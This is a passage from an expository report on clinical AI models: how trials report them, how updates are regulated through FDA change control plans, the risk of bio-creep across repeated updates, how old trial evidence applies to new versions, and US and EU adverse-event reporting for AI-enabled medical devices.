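| Which inputs were good enough to use | 4% |
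| Handling of poor or missing inputs | 0% |

These reviewers split each item into questions and counted it as reported only if the article answered every applicable question. For the item on the model's version, an article also had to state whether earlier studies had used the same version and whether it had changed during the trial. On a more lenient score, which gave credit for each answered question, the item on how researchers obtained inputs rose from 12 to 46 percent. The item on poor inputs was rarely reported under either score, reaching only 5 percent on the lenient one.

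The scores for version and access are about the same as in the 2024 audit, with no sign of improvement. However, the two audits covered different kinds of trials and used different rules, so comparing them cannot establish a trend.

All 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, compared with 6 of 38 reports on tools for patients and the public. For safety, this explanation matters more in reports on tools for patients, because a patient is less likely than a doctor to notice bad advice. A report on a symptom chatbot should state what users were told about interpreting its answers and when they were told to seek care.

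### Whether anyone enforces the standards

Journals are best placed to enforce reporting standards because they can refuse to publish an incomplete report. The 65 trials in the 2024 audit appeared in 52 journals. In May 2023, the instructions of only two of these journals required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist.

Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials of all kinds, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. They caution that this does not prove the endorsement was the cause, since journals with careful editors may be more likely to endorse guidelines. The audit of generative AI has the same problem. Reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64 percent of applicable AI items and the others 47 percent, but more careful authors may have been more likely to cite it, and only nine reports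 did. Even these nine often left out the version and the details of inputs.

The length of the guidelines makes them harder to enforce. The first CONSORT checklist, from 1996, fitted on half a page. According to *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles*, the detailed 2025 checklists run to 12 pages for CONSORT and 24 for SPIRIT, and there are 32 extensions of CONSORT and ten of SPIRIT. A researcher running a cluster trial of a sepsis alert might need the main checklist and at least two extensions.

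Software could do some of the checking. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) used six language models to assess 41 trials against 11 CONSORT-AI items. The best model's judgments matched those of earlier human reviewers 86.5 percent of the time. The models date from early 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But when Luo and colleagues assessed the trials themselves, they agreed only moderately with the earlier reviewers. The models had the most trouble with the criteria for input data. The 2024 auditors also struggled to distinguish these criteria from the handling of poor inputs, and clearer wording would help both human and automated checkers.

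Regulators, including the FDA and the UK's medicines and devices agency, have cited CONSORT-AI, but that does not oblige makers to follow the guideline. A regulator reviewing a product can ask its maker for details missing from a trial report. Hospitals choosing a product usually have less leverage and depend more on what researchers publish.

Funders and ethics committees could act earlier than journals by requiring protocols to follow SPIRIT-AI before a trial begins. A journal editor can make researchers add a version number to a finished article, but can't recover data that nobody recorded, such as how often the model failed to produce a score.

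### Harm from wrong outputs

CONSORT 2025 covers harms to patients, and CONSORT-AI covers errors by the model. Neither explains how to decide whether a wrong output harmed a patient, so researchers can report the harms and the errors without connecting them.

Suppose a sepsis model fails to raise an alert and the patient dies. The trial's safety records will show only a death from sepsis, which is common in such a trial. Someone has to check the model's log to discover the missed alert. Even then, it may be unclear whether the model contributed to the death. The nurse might have missed the signs without the model too, or might have checked the patient less often because of relying on the model.

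Researchers could show how they made these judgments by reporting, for each serious adverse event, whether the model's output was wrong, whether staff saw it, whether they followed it, and whether a correct output would probably have changed the care. The last is a matter of opinion, so two reviewers should judge it separately and the report should state how often they agreed. This would let readers see how the Kenyan researchers concluded that none of their serious adverse events was related to AI Consult.

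Errors are also hard to define for some products. An image reader that misses a tumour has made an error, but the 2024 auditors could not easily say what an error would be in a chatbot that gives talking therapy, apart from an obviously nonsensical reply. Researchers testing such a product should define serious errors in the protocol, such as failing to respond to a mention of suicide, and then count them. Comparing rates of harm in the two arms is still the best check, because it does not depend on anyone recognizing the error, but it needs a very large trial if the harm is rare.

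### Updates during a trial

CONSORT-AI requires researchers to report any change of model version during a trial and the reason for it, and CONSORT 2025 requires them to report any important change to the trial. Neither guideline explains how to analyse the results after such a change, or how large a change has to be before the trial is testing a different product. The CONSORT-AI working group left out models that keep learning during use because, in 2020, it knew of no real examples in health care.

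Suppose a maker updates a sepsis alert after 60 percent of a trial's patients have enrolled. The old version cuts the death rate from 15 to 12 percent, and the new one has no effect. If the researchers combine the results for both versions, the death rate in the alert arm is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 15, or 13.2 percent. The article would then report a benefit that the version now on sale does not provide.

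The protocol can reduce this risk by locking the model's version and allowing only urgent safety fixes. If the model changes anyway, researchers should report the results for each version separately and compare each with control patients from the same months. Each comparison will have fewer patients and a wider confidence interval. If the trial uses a language model run by an outside company, the researchers may not know that it has changed. They can ask the company for a fixed version or, failing that, give the model the same test questions every week and report any shift in its answers.

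## Applying trial evidence to updated models

A drug trial can stay useful for decades because pharmacies keep selling the molecule that was tested. A trial of a clinical model applies directly only to the version tested, which the maker may replace before the results come out. Hospitals and regulators must then decide how far the old result applies to the new version.

### Four ways to handle an update

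A maker can lock the tested version and keep selling it. The trial evidence then applies to the exact version on sale, but the maker cannot correct known errors, and the model may get worse through drift.

Repeating the trial for every version gives the best evidence but costs the most. A new version will usually differ less from the old one than from standard care, so a trial comparing the two versions needs more patients. In the invented sepsis trial, researchers who randomized patients needed about 4,720 per arm to detect a fall in deaths from 15 to 13 percent. By the same formula, they would need about 17,200 per arm to detect a further fall from 13 to 12 percent with a new version. A maker that releases a version every year would rarely finish such a trial before the next release.

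A cheaper option is to run both versions of the model on stored records and show that the new one is at least as accurate. This tests the model without its users, so it cannot show whether patients would do as well with the new version as they did in the trial.

A regulator can also approve a plan of changes in advance. Under US law, a maker normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker can release the updates listed in the plan without a new submission. The tests in the plan can be the same comparisons on stored records, but the regulator agrees to them before the maker trains the new version.

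### What a change control plan contains

Congress gave the FDA express power to approve these plans in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a 2024 version with the same title. Both versions ask for three documents:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. According to the 2024 version, it should also state how often updates will come, whether software or staff will carry them out, and whether all hospitals will get the same update.
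- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the criteria that a new version must meet.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends that a plan for updating a model contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might retrain the model on new patients, make it work with another brand of scanner, or add an input such as age. It might gather more data on one group of patients and then seek to name that group on the label. The product has to keep its intended use, so a maker could not use a plan to turn a stroke detector into a tumour detector.

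A plan for a sepsis alert might allow the maker to retrain the model once a year. The protocol could require a test on recent patients from five hospitals that supplied no training data. To pass, the new version might have to detect at least 80 percent of sepsis cases and raise alerts for at most 12 percent of patients. If it passed, the maker would record the results, update the label and release the new version.

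If the new version failed and the maker released it anyway, the product would generally become illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize it. A change outside the plan may need a new submission, and the 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether it does, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

The FDA also recommends that labels describe the changes a maker has made and the product's current performance. A hospital could then see whether the version on sale is the one tested in the published trial. The agency does not intend to re-examine updates that follow the plan, so patients' safety depends heavily on how good the original protocol was.

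The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. This mostly applies to future models, since current medical models are locked.

### Kim's objection to approving changes in advance

Kim argues that change control plans suit ordinary software better than machine learning. A programmer who fixes a bug generally knows which function will change and how. Makers most often update a medical model by replacing one or more layers with new ones that start from random values, then training those layers on new data. The experiment on the language model BERT showed that different starting values alone can greatly change a model's accuracy. A reviewer who approves "retraining on new data" therefore cannot know what the resulting model will do.

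One reply to Kim's objection is that the reviewer doesn't need to know how a retrained model will perform, because the plan commits the maker to testing it, and a bad model should fail. If three of ten retrained versions turn out badly, that is a reason to test all ten, and the protocol can require this. The objection is much stronger against plans with weak tests, and the FDA has set no minimum standard for validation.

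An updated model can perform well on average and still behave very differently from the old one. Suppose two versions of a sepsis alert each detect 900 of the same 1,000 cases. The 100 patients the new version misses could be entirely different from the 100 the old one missed. Nurses who had learned to watch for the kinds of cases the old version missed would be unprepared for the new errors. A protocol can reveal this change by requiring the maker to count the patients for whom the two versions disagree and to report results separately for important groups.

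Some models also take too long to test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of a blood test for cancer that the company GRAIL was developing. GRAIL's study compared each result with whether a doctor diagnosed cancer within 30 months. A maker that updated such a test every year could not check each new version on recent patients, because nobody would yet know which of them had cancer.

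### How small losses accumulate

A common test for an update is non-inferiority to the previous version. Suppose that a model detects 90 percent of cases and the margin is 2 percentage points. If each update only has to be non-inferior to the version before it, five updates could take sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent:

90 → 88 → 86 → 84 → 82 → 80

In the worst case, the model would then miss 200 of every 1,000 cases instead of 100, although every update had passed its test. An update that lost the full 2 points would usually fail a properly designed test, but one that lost slightly less could pass if the test set were large enough.

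Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last. Biostatisticians Feng and colleagues argue that the risk is greater for models because makers can change software quickly and easily.

Repeated testing also raises the chance that an unacceptable update will pass. If each such update has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and a maker submits one every month, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent, assuming the tests are independent.

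Feng and colleagues considered a stricter rule than simple non-inferiority. An update had to be non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly clears), and better on at least one of them. Even this rule allows bio-creep. With a margin of 5 points, a maker could alternate between two kinds of update:

| Update | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
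|---|---|---|
| Odd-numbered | −2.5 points | +1.25 points |
| Even-numbered | +1.25 points | −2.5 points |
| Total after two updates | −1.25 points | −1.25 points |

Each update satisfies the rule when compared with the previous version, yet after eight updates the model is 5 points worse on both measures. A well-meaning maker could cause a similar decline by repeatedly simplifying a model to use fewer or cheaper inputs.

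### Approval policies that limit the decline

Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every approved version, not just the latest. The test starts with the oldest version and stops at the first comparison the update fails. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. Each test uses up part of an allowance for errors, and the maker gets that part back when the test drops out of the window.

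A second version of the policy gives the maker extra allowance when an update proves better than the best earlier one. It rewards proven improvements rather than approvals because a maker could otherwise collect rewards by switching back and forth between two similar models.

The researchers compared these policies with simpler ones in simulations. In one, the proposed updates slowly got worse, as in the example above. In another, they improved for a while and then alternated between worsening and improving. In a third, the maker kept retraining the same model on more patients.

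| Policy | Final sensitivity, worsening updates | Final sensitivity, mixed updates | Average sensitivity, retraining on more patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
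| The same, with credit for improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing each update with the latest version worked well when updates were mixed but allowed a loss of about 7 points when they kept getting worse. Comparing each update with the original prevented most of that loss but let an improved model slide back towards its starting point. The two policies that used all approved versions came close to the best result in both simulations.

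This protection slowed approval. In a simulation where the maker retrained the model on more patients, nearly every update was an improvement, and approving every update gave an average sensitivity almost 10 points higher than the proposed policies did. The gap would probably be smaller for a real product, because the simulated maker started with a model trained on only 20 patients. All the policies that allowed updates ended the simulation with a sensitivity of about 95 percent.

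A change control plan could include a similar safeguard by setting a fixed minimum, such as 88 percent sensitivity, below which no version could fall. The maker could raise the minimum whenever a version proved better. If the plan instead allowed each version to score up to 2 points below the last, sensitivity could keep declining with each update.

The law already limits bio-creep between companies' products. When a maker seeks 510(k) clearance by comparison with a competitor's model, it must compare its model with the version that existed before any changes made under the competitor's plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

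The study's guarantees depend on conditions staying fairly stable. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models change over time, their policy approved updates that looked good only briefly. Average sensitivity was 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for the locked original. This limitation is serious because a change in patients or equipment is one of the main reasons to update a model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that still control errors when the data shift.

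Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review a model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval of updates in between. They studied only models that inform decisions and that regulators judge by accuracy. Their approval policies can keep a sepsis alert from becoming less accurate, but regulators would need other evidence to know whether it still saves lives.

### Estimating a new version's effect from an old trial

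In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst start from a trial that randomizes hospitals and ask what would have happened if some had used a different model. The trial provides direct evidence for patients for whom the new version gives the same output as a version in the trial, but it may provide none for other patients.

The model's reputation complicates even the first group, because nurses may respond less to an alert from a model that often raises false alarms. Chen and Oberst therefore assume that a patient's outcome depends on the patient's condition, the model's output and the model's overall performance, such as its false-alarm rate. They add three more assumptions:

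- Performance monotonicity: for the same patient and the same output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
- Neutral actions: one output, such as "no alert", has the same effect as having no model at all. Results from the control arm then show what happens to patients for whom the new version stays silent.
- Bounded outcomes: the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. Survival is 0 for a patient who dies and 1 for a patient who lives.

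The third assumption is true by definition for survival, but the other two could be false. A doctor who trusts an accurate model may stop checking it and follow its occasional wrong advice, which would violate performance monotonicity. Nurses may also take the absence of an alert to mean that a patient is safe and check that patient less often, in which case "no alert" would not be neutral.

A trial can reveal some of these failures. To test monotonicity, researchers find the patients for whom two models in the trial would give the same output. If these patients do worse in the hospitals with the better model, the assumption is false. To test neutrality, they compare outcomes between the arms for patients who would get no alert from either model. The control arm can serve as one of the two models, since it never alerts anyone.

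Passing these tests does not prove the assumptions. The tests compare averages, which can hide harm to a few patients when many others benefit. They also need large samples, because a one-percentage-point difference in death rates is as hard to detect here as in the main trial.

### Lowering or raising the alert threshold

In another invented trial of a sepsis alert, the model alerts staff to the 20 percent of patients with the highest risk scores. Overall survival is 85 percent in the control arm and 87 percent with the model.

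| Patients, by risk score | Share of all patients | Survival without an alert | Survival with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10% | 57% | 70% |
| High | 10% | 73% | 80% |
| Medium | 10% | 83% | Never tested |
| Low | 70% | 91% | Never tested |

The maker now wants to lower the threshold so that the medium-risk patients also trigger alerts. No arm of the trial ever alerted staff to these patients. The alerts might save all of them, or they might distract staff so badly that all of them die. Neither is plausible, but the trial data alone cannot rule out either. The range of possible results for overall survival is therefore at least this wide:

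width = share of newly alerted patients × (highest outcome − lowest outcome)

width = 0.10 × (1 − 0) = 10 percentage points

If the new version performs as well overall as the old one, the other patients contribute 0.7 × 91 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 78.7 points. Overall survival would be between 78.7 and 88.7 percent. This range includes both the 85 percent in the control arm and the 87 percent with the tested version, so the trial cannot show whether the new threshold keeps the 2-point benefit.

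The range is even wider if the lower threshold causes more false alarms and staff lose trust in the model. Staff might then ignore alerts for patients in the top two groups or respond badly to them, so the trial gives no useful minimum for those patients either. The lower end of the range falls another 15 points, to 63.7 percent.

A higher threshold is much easier to assess. Suppose that the new version alerts staff only to the highest-risk tenth of patients and raises fewer false alarms. The trial includes such patients with alerts, and by the monotonicity assumption they should survive at least as often as before. For the high-risk patients who lose their alerts, the control arm shows what to expect. The minimum for overall survival is:

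0.7 × 91 + 0.1 × 83 + 0.1 × 73 + 0.1 × 70 = 86.3 percent

With large enough samples, the hospital could conclude that the new threshold is at least 1.3 points better than no model, though it might still be slightly worse than the old threshold. A real analysis would also need a confidence interval around each limit, and the figures apply only to patients and care like those in the trial.

The result also depends on how researchers measure performance. Raising a model's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more cases. If missed cases influence nurses' trust more than false alarms do, the new version counts as worse and the minimum no longer holds. Chen and Oberst acknowledge that a single number may be too simple a measure of performance.

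They also acknowledge that their ranges are pessimistic and suggest that researchers might sometimes assume that alerts do no harm. Under that assumption, at least 83 percent of the medium-risk patients would survive in the example with the lower threshold and equal performance. The range would shrink to between 87 and 88.7 percent, and the new threshold would look safe. But false alarms can lead to needless antibiotics and take staff away from other patients, and the trial was meant to find out whether alerts do more good than harm.

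Based on the width formula, a maker can check any update by running the old and new versions on the same stored records and counting the patients whom only the new version flags. If these patients make up 0.2 percent of all patients, they add only 0.2 points of uncertainty to a 2-point benefit. If retraining has changed the output for 5 percent of patients, the old trial is weak evidence for the new version, even if both versions have the same accuracy and alert rate. A regulator could limit this share in the change control plan.

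### Including several models in one trial

Chen and Oberst recommend that trials include several models that differ in their outputs and performance. A third arm with a lower threshold would have shown what happens when staff receive alerts about medium-risk patients. A later version of the model could then combine outputs tested in different arms. Researchers also need at least two models, or one model and a control arm, to test the assumptions.

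Chen and Oberst illustrate this with a simulated trial of 5,000 patients in four equal groups. One model alerts staff to the second group, another to the third and fourth, and a control arm raises no alerts. Doctors in the simulation already watch the first group closely, so an alert adds little there. Two new models are then available:

| New model | Groups it flags | Accuracy | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|
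| A | Second, third and fourth | 47.5% | 71% |
| B | First and second | 62.5% | 48% |

These percentages follow from the values that Chen and Oberst chose. Model A is less accurate but helps far more patients, because it flags those who benefit from an alert. Every output it gives had appeared in some arm of the trial, and its estimated minimum survival rate was higher than the rate for either tested model. Model B flags the first group, which no model in the trial had flagged, so the estimated range for its survival rate was much wider. The simulation was built to satisfy the assumptions, so it shows that the method can work but not that real hospitals behave this way.

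Extra arms make a trial much larger. In the invented sepsis trial that randomized hospitals, each arm needed 71 of them, so a third arm would raise the total from 142 to 213. Adding an arm makes most sense when the maker already expects to change the threshold or when hospitals are likely to choose their own. Staff would also have to take the extra model seriously. A model that flagged everyone would produce alerts for every kind of patient, but nurses would soon ignore them, and researchers would learn little about how nurses respond to a useful model.

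### Products built on a supplier's language model

A change control plan cannot work if an outside supplier can change a product's language model before the maker has tested the new version. The maker therefore needs a contract that fixes the version and requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. The maker can then treat each new version as a proposed update and put it through the plan's protocol.

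Withdrawing the old version also makes it harder to evaluate and replace. The policies of Feng and colleagues compare versions on newly collected patient data, but nobody can run a withdrawn model on new patients. Nor can the maker roll back to the old version if the replacement proves worse. A maker avoids both problems if it runs the model on its own computers and is allowed to keep a copy of the model's parameters.

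Chen and Oberst's method is hard to apply to free text because it relies on finding patients for whom the old and new versions give the same output, and two language models will rarely write identical answers. It also assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which is often untrue of language models.

Researchers could sort a symptom chatbot's answers into a few categories, such as "call an ambulance", "see a doctor this week" and "stay at home", and count the patients whose category changes with the new version. If 3 percent of patients receive advice that no arm of the trial gave to similar patients, the range of possible values for an outcome such as survival is at least 3 percentage points wide. This calculation assumes that wording within a category doesn't matter. A patient may well ignore a vague suggestion to see a doctor but act on a clear explanation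 of why the visit is urgent.

A trial of such a product is therefore good evidence only while the maker keeps the tested version and its settings. If the supplier offers both the old and new versions for a few months, hospitals could use their records systems to randomly assign clinicians to one or the other. That would quickly show whether clinicians act differently with the new version, though detecting a difference in deaths would usually require many hospitals.

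## Detecting and reporting adverse events

Once a drug is on sale, its maker and regulators collect reports of harms that the trials missed, look for patterns and act on them. This is called pharmacovigilance. Makers and hospitals can follow the same steps for a clinical model, but harm from a model is harder to detect. A drug often causes a new reaction, such as a rash or liver failure, whereas a model often does harm by leaving an existing illness untreated, and the result looks like the ordinary course of the illness.

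### Defining a reportable event

In drug safety, an adverse event is any harm during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. US device law requires reports of a narrower group of events. The Code of Federal Regulations section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (eCFR) requires a manufacturer to report a death or serious injury when there is good reason to think that its device may have caused or contributed to it. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm. *How does FDA define the terms used in this part?* (Chan Robles) includes user error, labelling and inadequate design in the definition of "caused or contributed", so a manufacturer can't leave out an event just because a nurse made the final mistake.

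For a sepsis alert, a hospital could record five kinds of event:

| Event | Example | Must the maker report it under US device law? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | A patient with sepsis gets a low score and dies | Yes, if the score may have contributed |
| Missing output | The laboratory feed fails and the model gives no scores for six hours | Yes, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
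| Misuse | A ward uses an adult model on children, and a child comes to serious harm | Yes, if the model may have contributed |
| Harm from following the model | A doctor treats a false alarm with antibiotics and the patient has a severe allergic reaction | Yes, if the alert may have contributed |
| Harm from ignoring the model | A nurse dismisses a correct alert, the thirtieth of the shift, and the patient dies | Arguable, but yes if the number of alerts may have been a factor |

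The last three rows deserve as much attention as the first two. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) summarizes an analysis by Lyell and colleagues of reports about AI-enabled devices. Most of the reports described technical faults, but those about human use or workflow were four times as likely to involve harm to a patient. Hospitals should also record wrong outputs that staff caught in time. These errors are more common than injuries and reveal the same faults earlier, but makers often have no duty to report them.

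A gradual loss of accuracy fits these categories less well. The engineering company StarFish Medical argues, partly correctly, that makers have no way to report this drift because it is not technically a malfunction. Federal rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, including claims on the label, or otherwise to perform as intended. If a model is labeled as detecting 80 percent of cases and now detects 65 percent, the maker would struggle to argue that it is performing as intended. But someone has to measure the decline first, which requires data from many patients because it can't be detected from a single case.

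A model can contribute to harm even when it performs exactly as promised. A sepsis alert that detects 80 percent of cases misses one in five, and its maker could regard each missed case as expected performance. Under US law, the maker would still have to report a death to which the alert's failure may have contributed. A hospital can avoid arguments about individual cases by recording every missed case that led to serious harm and letting analysts decide whether there are more than expected from the detection rate on the label.

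### Recording the version and the input

A useful drug report identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and an event. For some drugs, such as vaccines, the batch number matters too. A report about a model needs more, because the same product may run as different versions at different hospitals and give each patient a different output. For a sepsis alert, the hospital's system should save:

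- the model version and the alert threshold
- the input values, with the times at which they reached the model
- the score, and whether the alert appeared on anyone's screen
- what the staff member did next, and when

For a product based on a language model, the record should also include the full conversation and the set-up details that a trial report should give, such as the system prompt. The system has to save all this automatically, because a nurse who fills in a form two days later can't reconstruct it.

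The FDA's MAUDE database has no field specifically for a machine-learning model's software version, threshold, input or output. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists fields such as brand name, model number, catalogue number, lot number, expiry date and whether the device is an implant. Manufacturers can put the missing details in the free-text description, but analysts can't sort thousands of reports by software version if each manufacturer words it differently.

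The codes for device problems are also too broad. One of the most common is "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which appeared 156,996 times in openFDA's count for April to August 2026. It could describe a missed tumour or a faulty blood glucose sensor. "Computer Software Problem" appeared 11,850 times and could mean anything from a frozen screen to a wrong diagnosis.

### Judging whether the model caused the harm

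Drug-safety staff use standard questions, such as the ten on the 1981 Naranjo scale, to judge whether a drug caused an adverse event. Two of the most informative are whether the patient improved after stopping the drug and whether the reaction returned when the patient took it again. Neither question works when a model misses a diagnosis, because issuing the missing alert afterwards would not make the illness disappear.

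Errors can be easier to investigate in models than in drugs because the maker can rerun the same version of the model on the original input, if the hospital saved it. The maker can then correct a suspicious value, such as a blood pressure typed in the wrong box, and see whether the missing alert appears. If the output varies between runs, the maker can repeat the test many times to estimate how often the error occurs. These tests can show why the output was wrong, but whether a correct output would have helped the patient remains a matter of judgment.

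That judgment can go badly wrong when reviewers take one case at a time. In the invented sepsis trial, 15 percent of high-risk patients died without alerts and 13 percent with them. Suppose that a fault now stops the alerts for 1,000 such patients:

deaths without alerts = 0.15 × 1,000 = 150

deaths with alerts = 0.13 × 1,000 = 130

The fault causes about 20 deaths. If alerts never kill anyone, each of the 150 patients who died had, on average, a 20/150 (13 percent) chance of being saved by an alert. A reviewer could examine all 150 deaths, conclude each time that the patient would probably have died anyway, and miss all 20 deaths the fault caused. Reviewers should therefore avoid a simple yes or no about whether the fault caused a death. They can classify each case as "unlikely", "possible" or "probable", and pass the possible ones on for analysis as a group.

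US law sets a suitably low bar for reporting, since it only requires that the device "may have" contributed to the event. The maker must then investigate each event and evaluate its cause. It must send a further report if it later obtains information missing from the first.

This arrangement makes the company that sells the product the main judge of whether the product did harm. A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed rather than to the AI, and said that no patient was harmed. The company may be right, but outsiders can't check because it declined to explain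 fully what went wrong in each case. An independent review by someone with access to the saved inputs would be more convincing.

### Who must report, and when

The US deadlines below come from FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, and the EU deadlines from Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation.

| Who reports | Event | Deadline after becoming aware | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US maker | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | 30 calendar days | FDA |
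| US maker | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | 5 work days | FDA |
| US hospital | Death | 10 work days | FDA and the maker |
| US hospital | Serious injury | 10 work days | The maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown |
| EU maker | Serious threat to public health | 2 days | National authority |
| EU maker | Death or unexpected serious decline in a patient's health | 10 days | National authority |
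| EU maker | Other serious incident | 15 days | National authority |

US hospitals must also send the FDA a yearly summary by 1 January. They don't have to report malfunctions that have harmed nobody. Doctors' offices are exempt from these duties, so a family doctor whose software misses a melanoma may report this to the FDA but doesn't have to. MedDeviceGuide's *Adverse-Event Reporting Compared* calls the US system unusual because makers, importers and hospitals each have their own reporting duty. For most drugs, US federal law requires makers but not hospitals to report adverse events, with a deadline of 15 calendar days for those that are serious and unexpected. On paper, American hospitals therefore have a stricter reporting duty for a sepsis alert that counts as a device than for an antibiotic.

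EU law leaves hospitals' reporting duties to the member states, which must encourage health professionals and patients to report incidents. Some, including Germany, require professional users to report them. An EU manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. It must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. That rule suits models because a rise in false alarms may be the first sign of drift.

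The AI Act will add few reporting requirements for most of these products. As adopted in 2024, it requires incident reports on AI-enabled devices only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and leaves the reporting of injuries to device law.

Reporting duties are less clear when a hospital has built the model itself. In the United States, a licensed practitioner who makes a device solely for their own patients is exempt from reporting, as is a person who makes one only for their own research or teaching (FindLaw). A hospital is not a practitioner, so the exemption doesn't obviously cover a model that hundreds of its doctors use. If the hospital counts as the maker, it has the maker's 30-day reporting duty as well as its own 10-day duty. If it is exempt as a maker, it would still have to tell the FDA about deaths, provided the model is a device. But hospitals send reports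 of serious injuries to the maker, which here is the hospital itself, so those reports might never reach anyone outside it.

In the EU, a hospital that makes a device for its own use is exempt from most of the device regulation, including the reporting deadlines for manufacturers. It must still review its experience with the device and correct any problems, and national law may require more.

US federal law does not require anyone to report adverse events involving decision-support software that falls outside the definition of a device, whoever made it. In 2026 the FDA asked for comments by 13 August on how such software affects patient safety, for a report on its risks and benefits. Until the law changes, a hospital can get much the same protection through a contract that requires the supplier to investigate reports within a fixed time and warn other customers.

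### What the reports in MAUDE contain

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. Manufacturers submit almost 97 percent of them, and voluntary reporters such as doctors and patients submit only 0.7 percent, according to studies that Price cites. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, or roughly one in 7,000 of all device reports. At least 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest may concern hardware, since the list includes scanners and implants with AI features.

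*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examines adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023 on about 950 devices. According to Price, 98 percent of the reports concerned five devices. Most described the problem only as a "malfunction", and many left out the date or place of the event or the reporter's occupation. It is more likely that hardly anyone reports errors in the other 900 or more devices than that those devices are very safe. A sepsis alert that misses a patient gives no sign that it has failed, so staff have no reason to file a report.

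Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and judged that the AI may have contributed to the reported problem in 108 (25 percent). Another 148 (34 percent) contained too little information to tell. If the AI was a possible factor in the same share of these unclear reports as in the rest, the total would be about 165. More detailed reports would therefore have been more useful than a larger number of them.

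Many reports also arrive late. In one study of manufacturers' first reports to MAUDE from September 2019 to December 2022, almost a third missed the deadline, most of them by more than six months (RAPS). A manufacturer could release several versions of a model in six months.

*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a newer study in *The BMJ*, which found that makers increasingly combine events in summary reports. The FDA said it had ended an earlier summary-reporting programme in 2019, but it continued to allow these reports through exemptions it didn't make public. Of the summary reports, 57 percent identified no problem with the device or its use, and 38 percent gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. Eleven percent wrongly described several events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study covers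 all devices, so it doesn't show how often makers of clinical models do this.

Even complete and punctual reports would have three serious limits.

MAUDE does not record how often hospitals use a product, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. If one image reader has 50 reports from a million scans and another has 10 from 20,000, the first has five times as many reports, but the second has ten times the rate (50 per 100,000 scans compared with 5). FDA warns in *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* that the reports alone can't establish how common an event is or what caused it. This is easy to fix for software, which can count its own uses. EU makers of higher-risk devices already have to estimate the number of users in their periodic safety reports.

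Doctors can spot a model's false alarms more easily than its missed cases, because only the false alarms appear on a screen. If a radiologist and an image-reading model both miss a tumour, the radiologist reports the scan as clear and no one looks further. MAUDE will therefore overrepresent false alarms relative to missed cases, which often do more harm.

A tumour that a model misses on a scan may not cause symptoms until two years later, when the patient is at another hospital. The doctor who diagnoses it has no reason to ask which software version read the old scan, and the maker's 30-day reporting period doesn't begin until someone tells the maker. Drug-safety researchers have the same problem with cancers that appear years after treatment, so they link prescription records to cancer registries. Hospitals could link model outputs to the same registries, but they would have to keep the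 outputs for years. Breast-screening services do something similar when they review the earlier mammograms of women whose cancers are diagnosed between screenings.

### The FDA's new reporting system

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database to replace seven older ones for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. The FDA said that the old databases cost about $37 million a year to run and that device reports would move to AEMS by the end of May. The transfer was apparently not complete by then, because The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still drew on fresh data from MAUDE, the older device database, in August.

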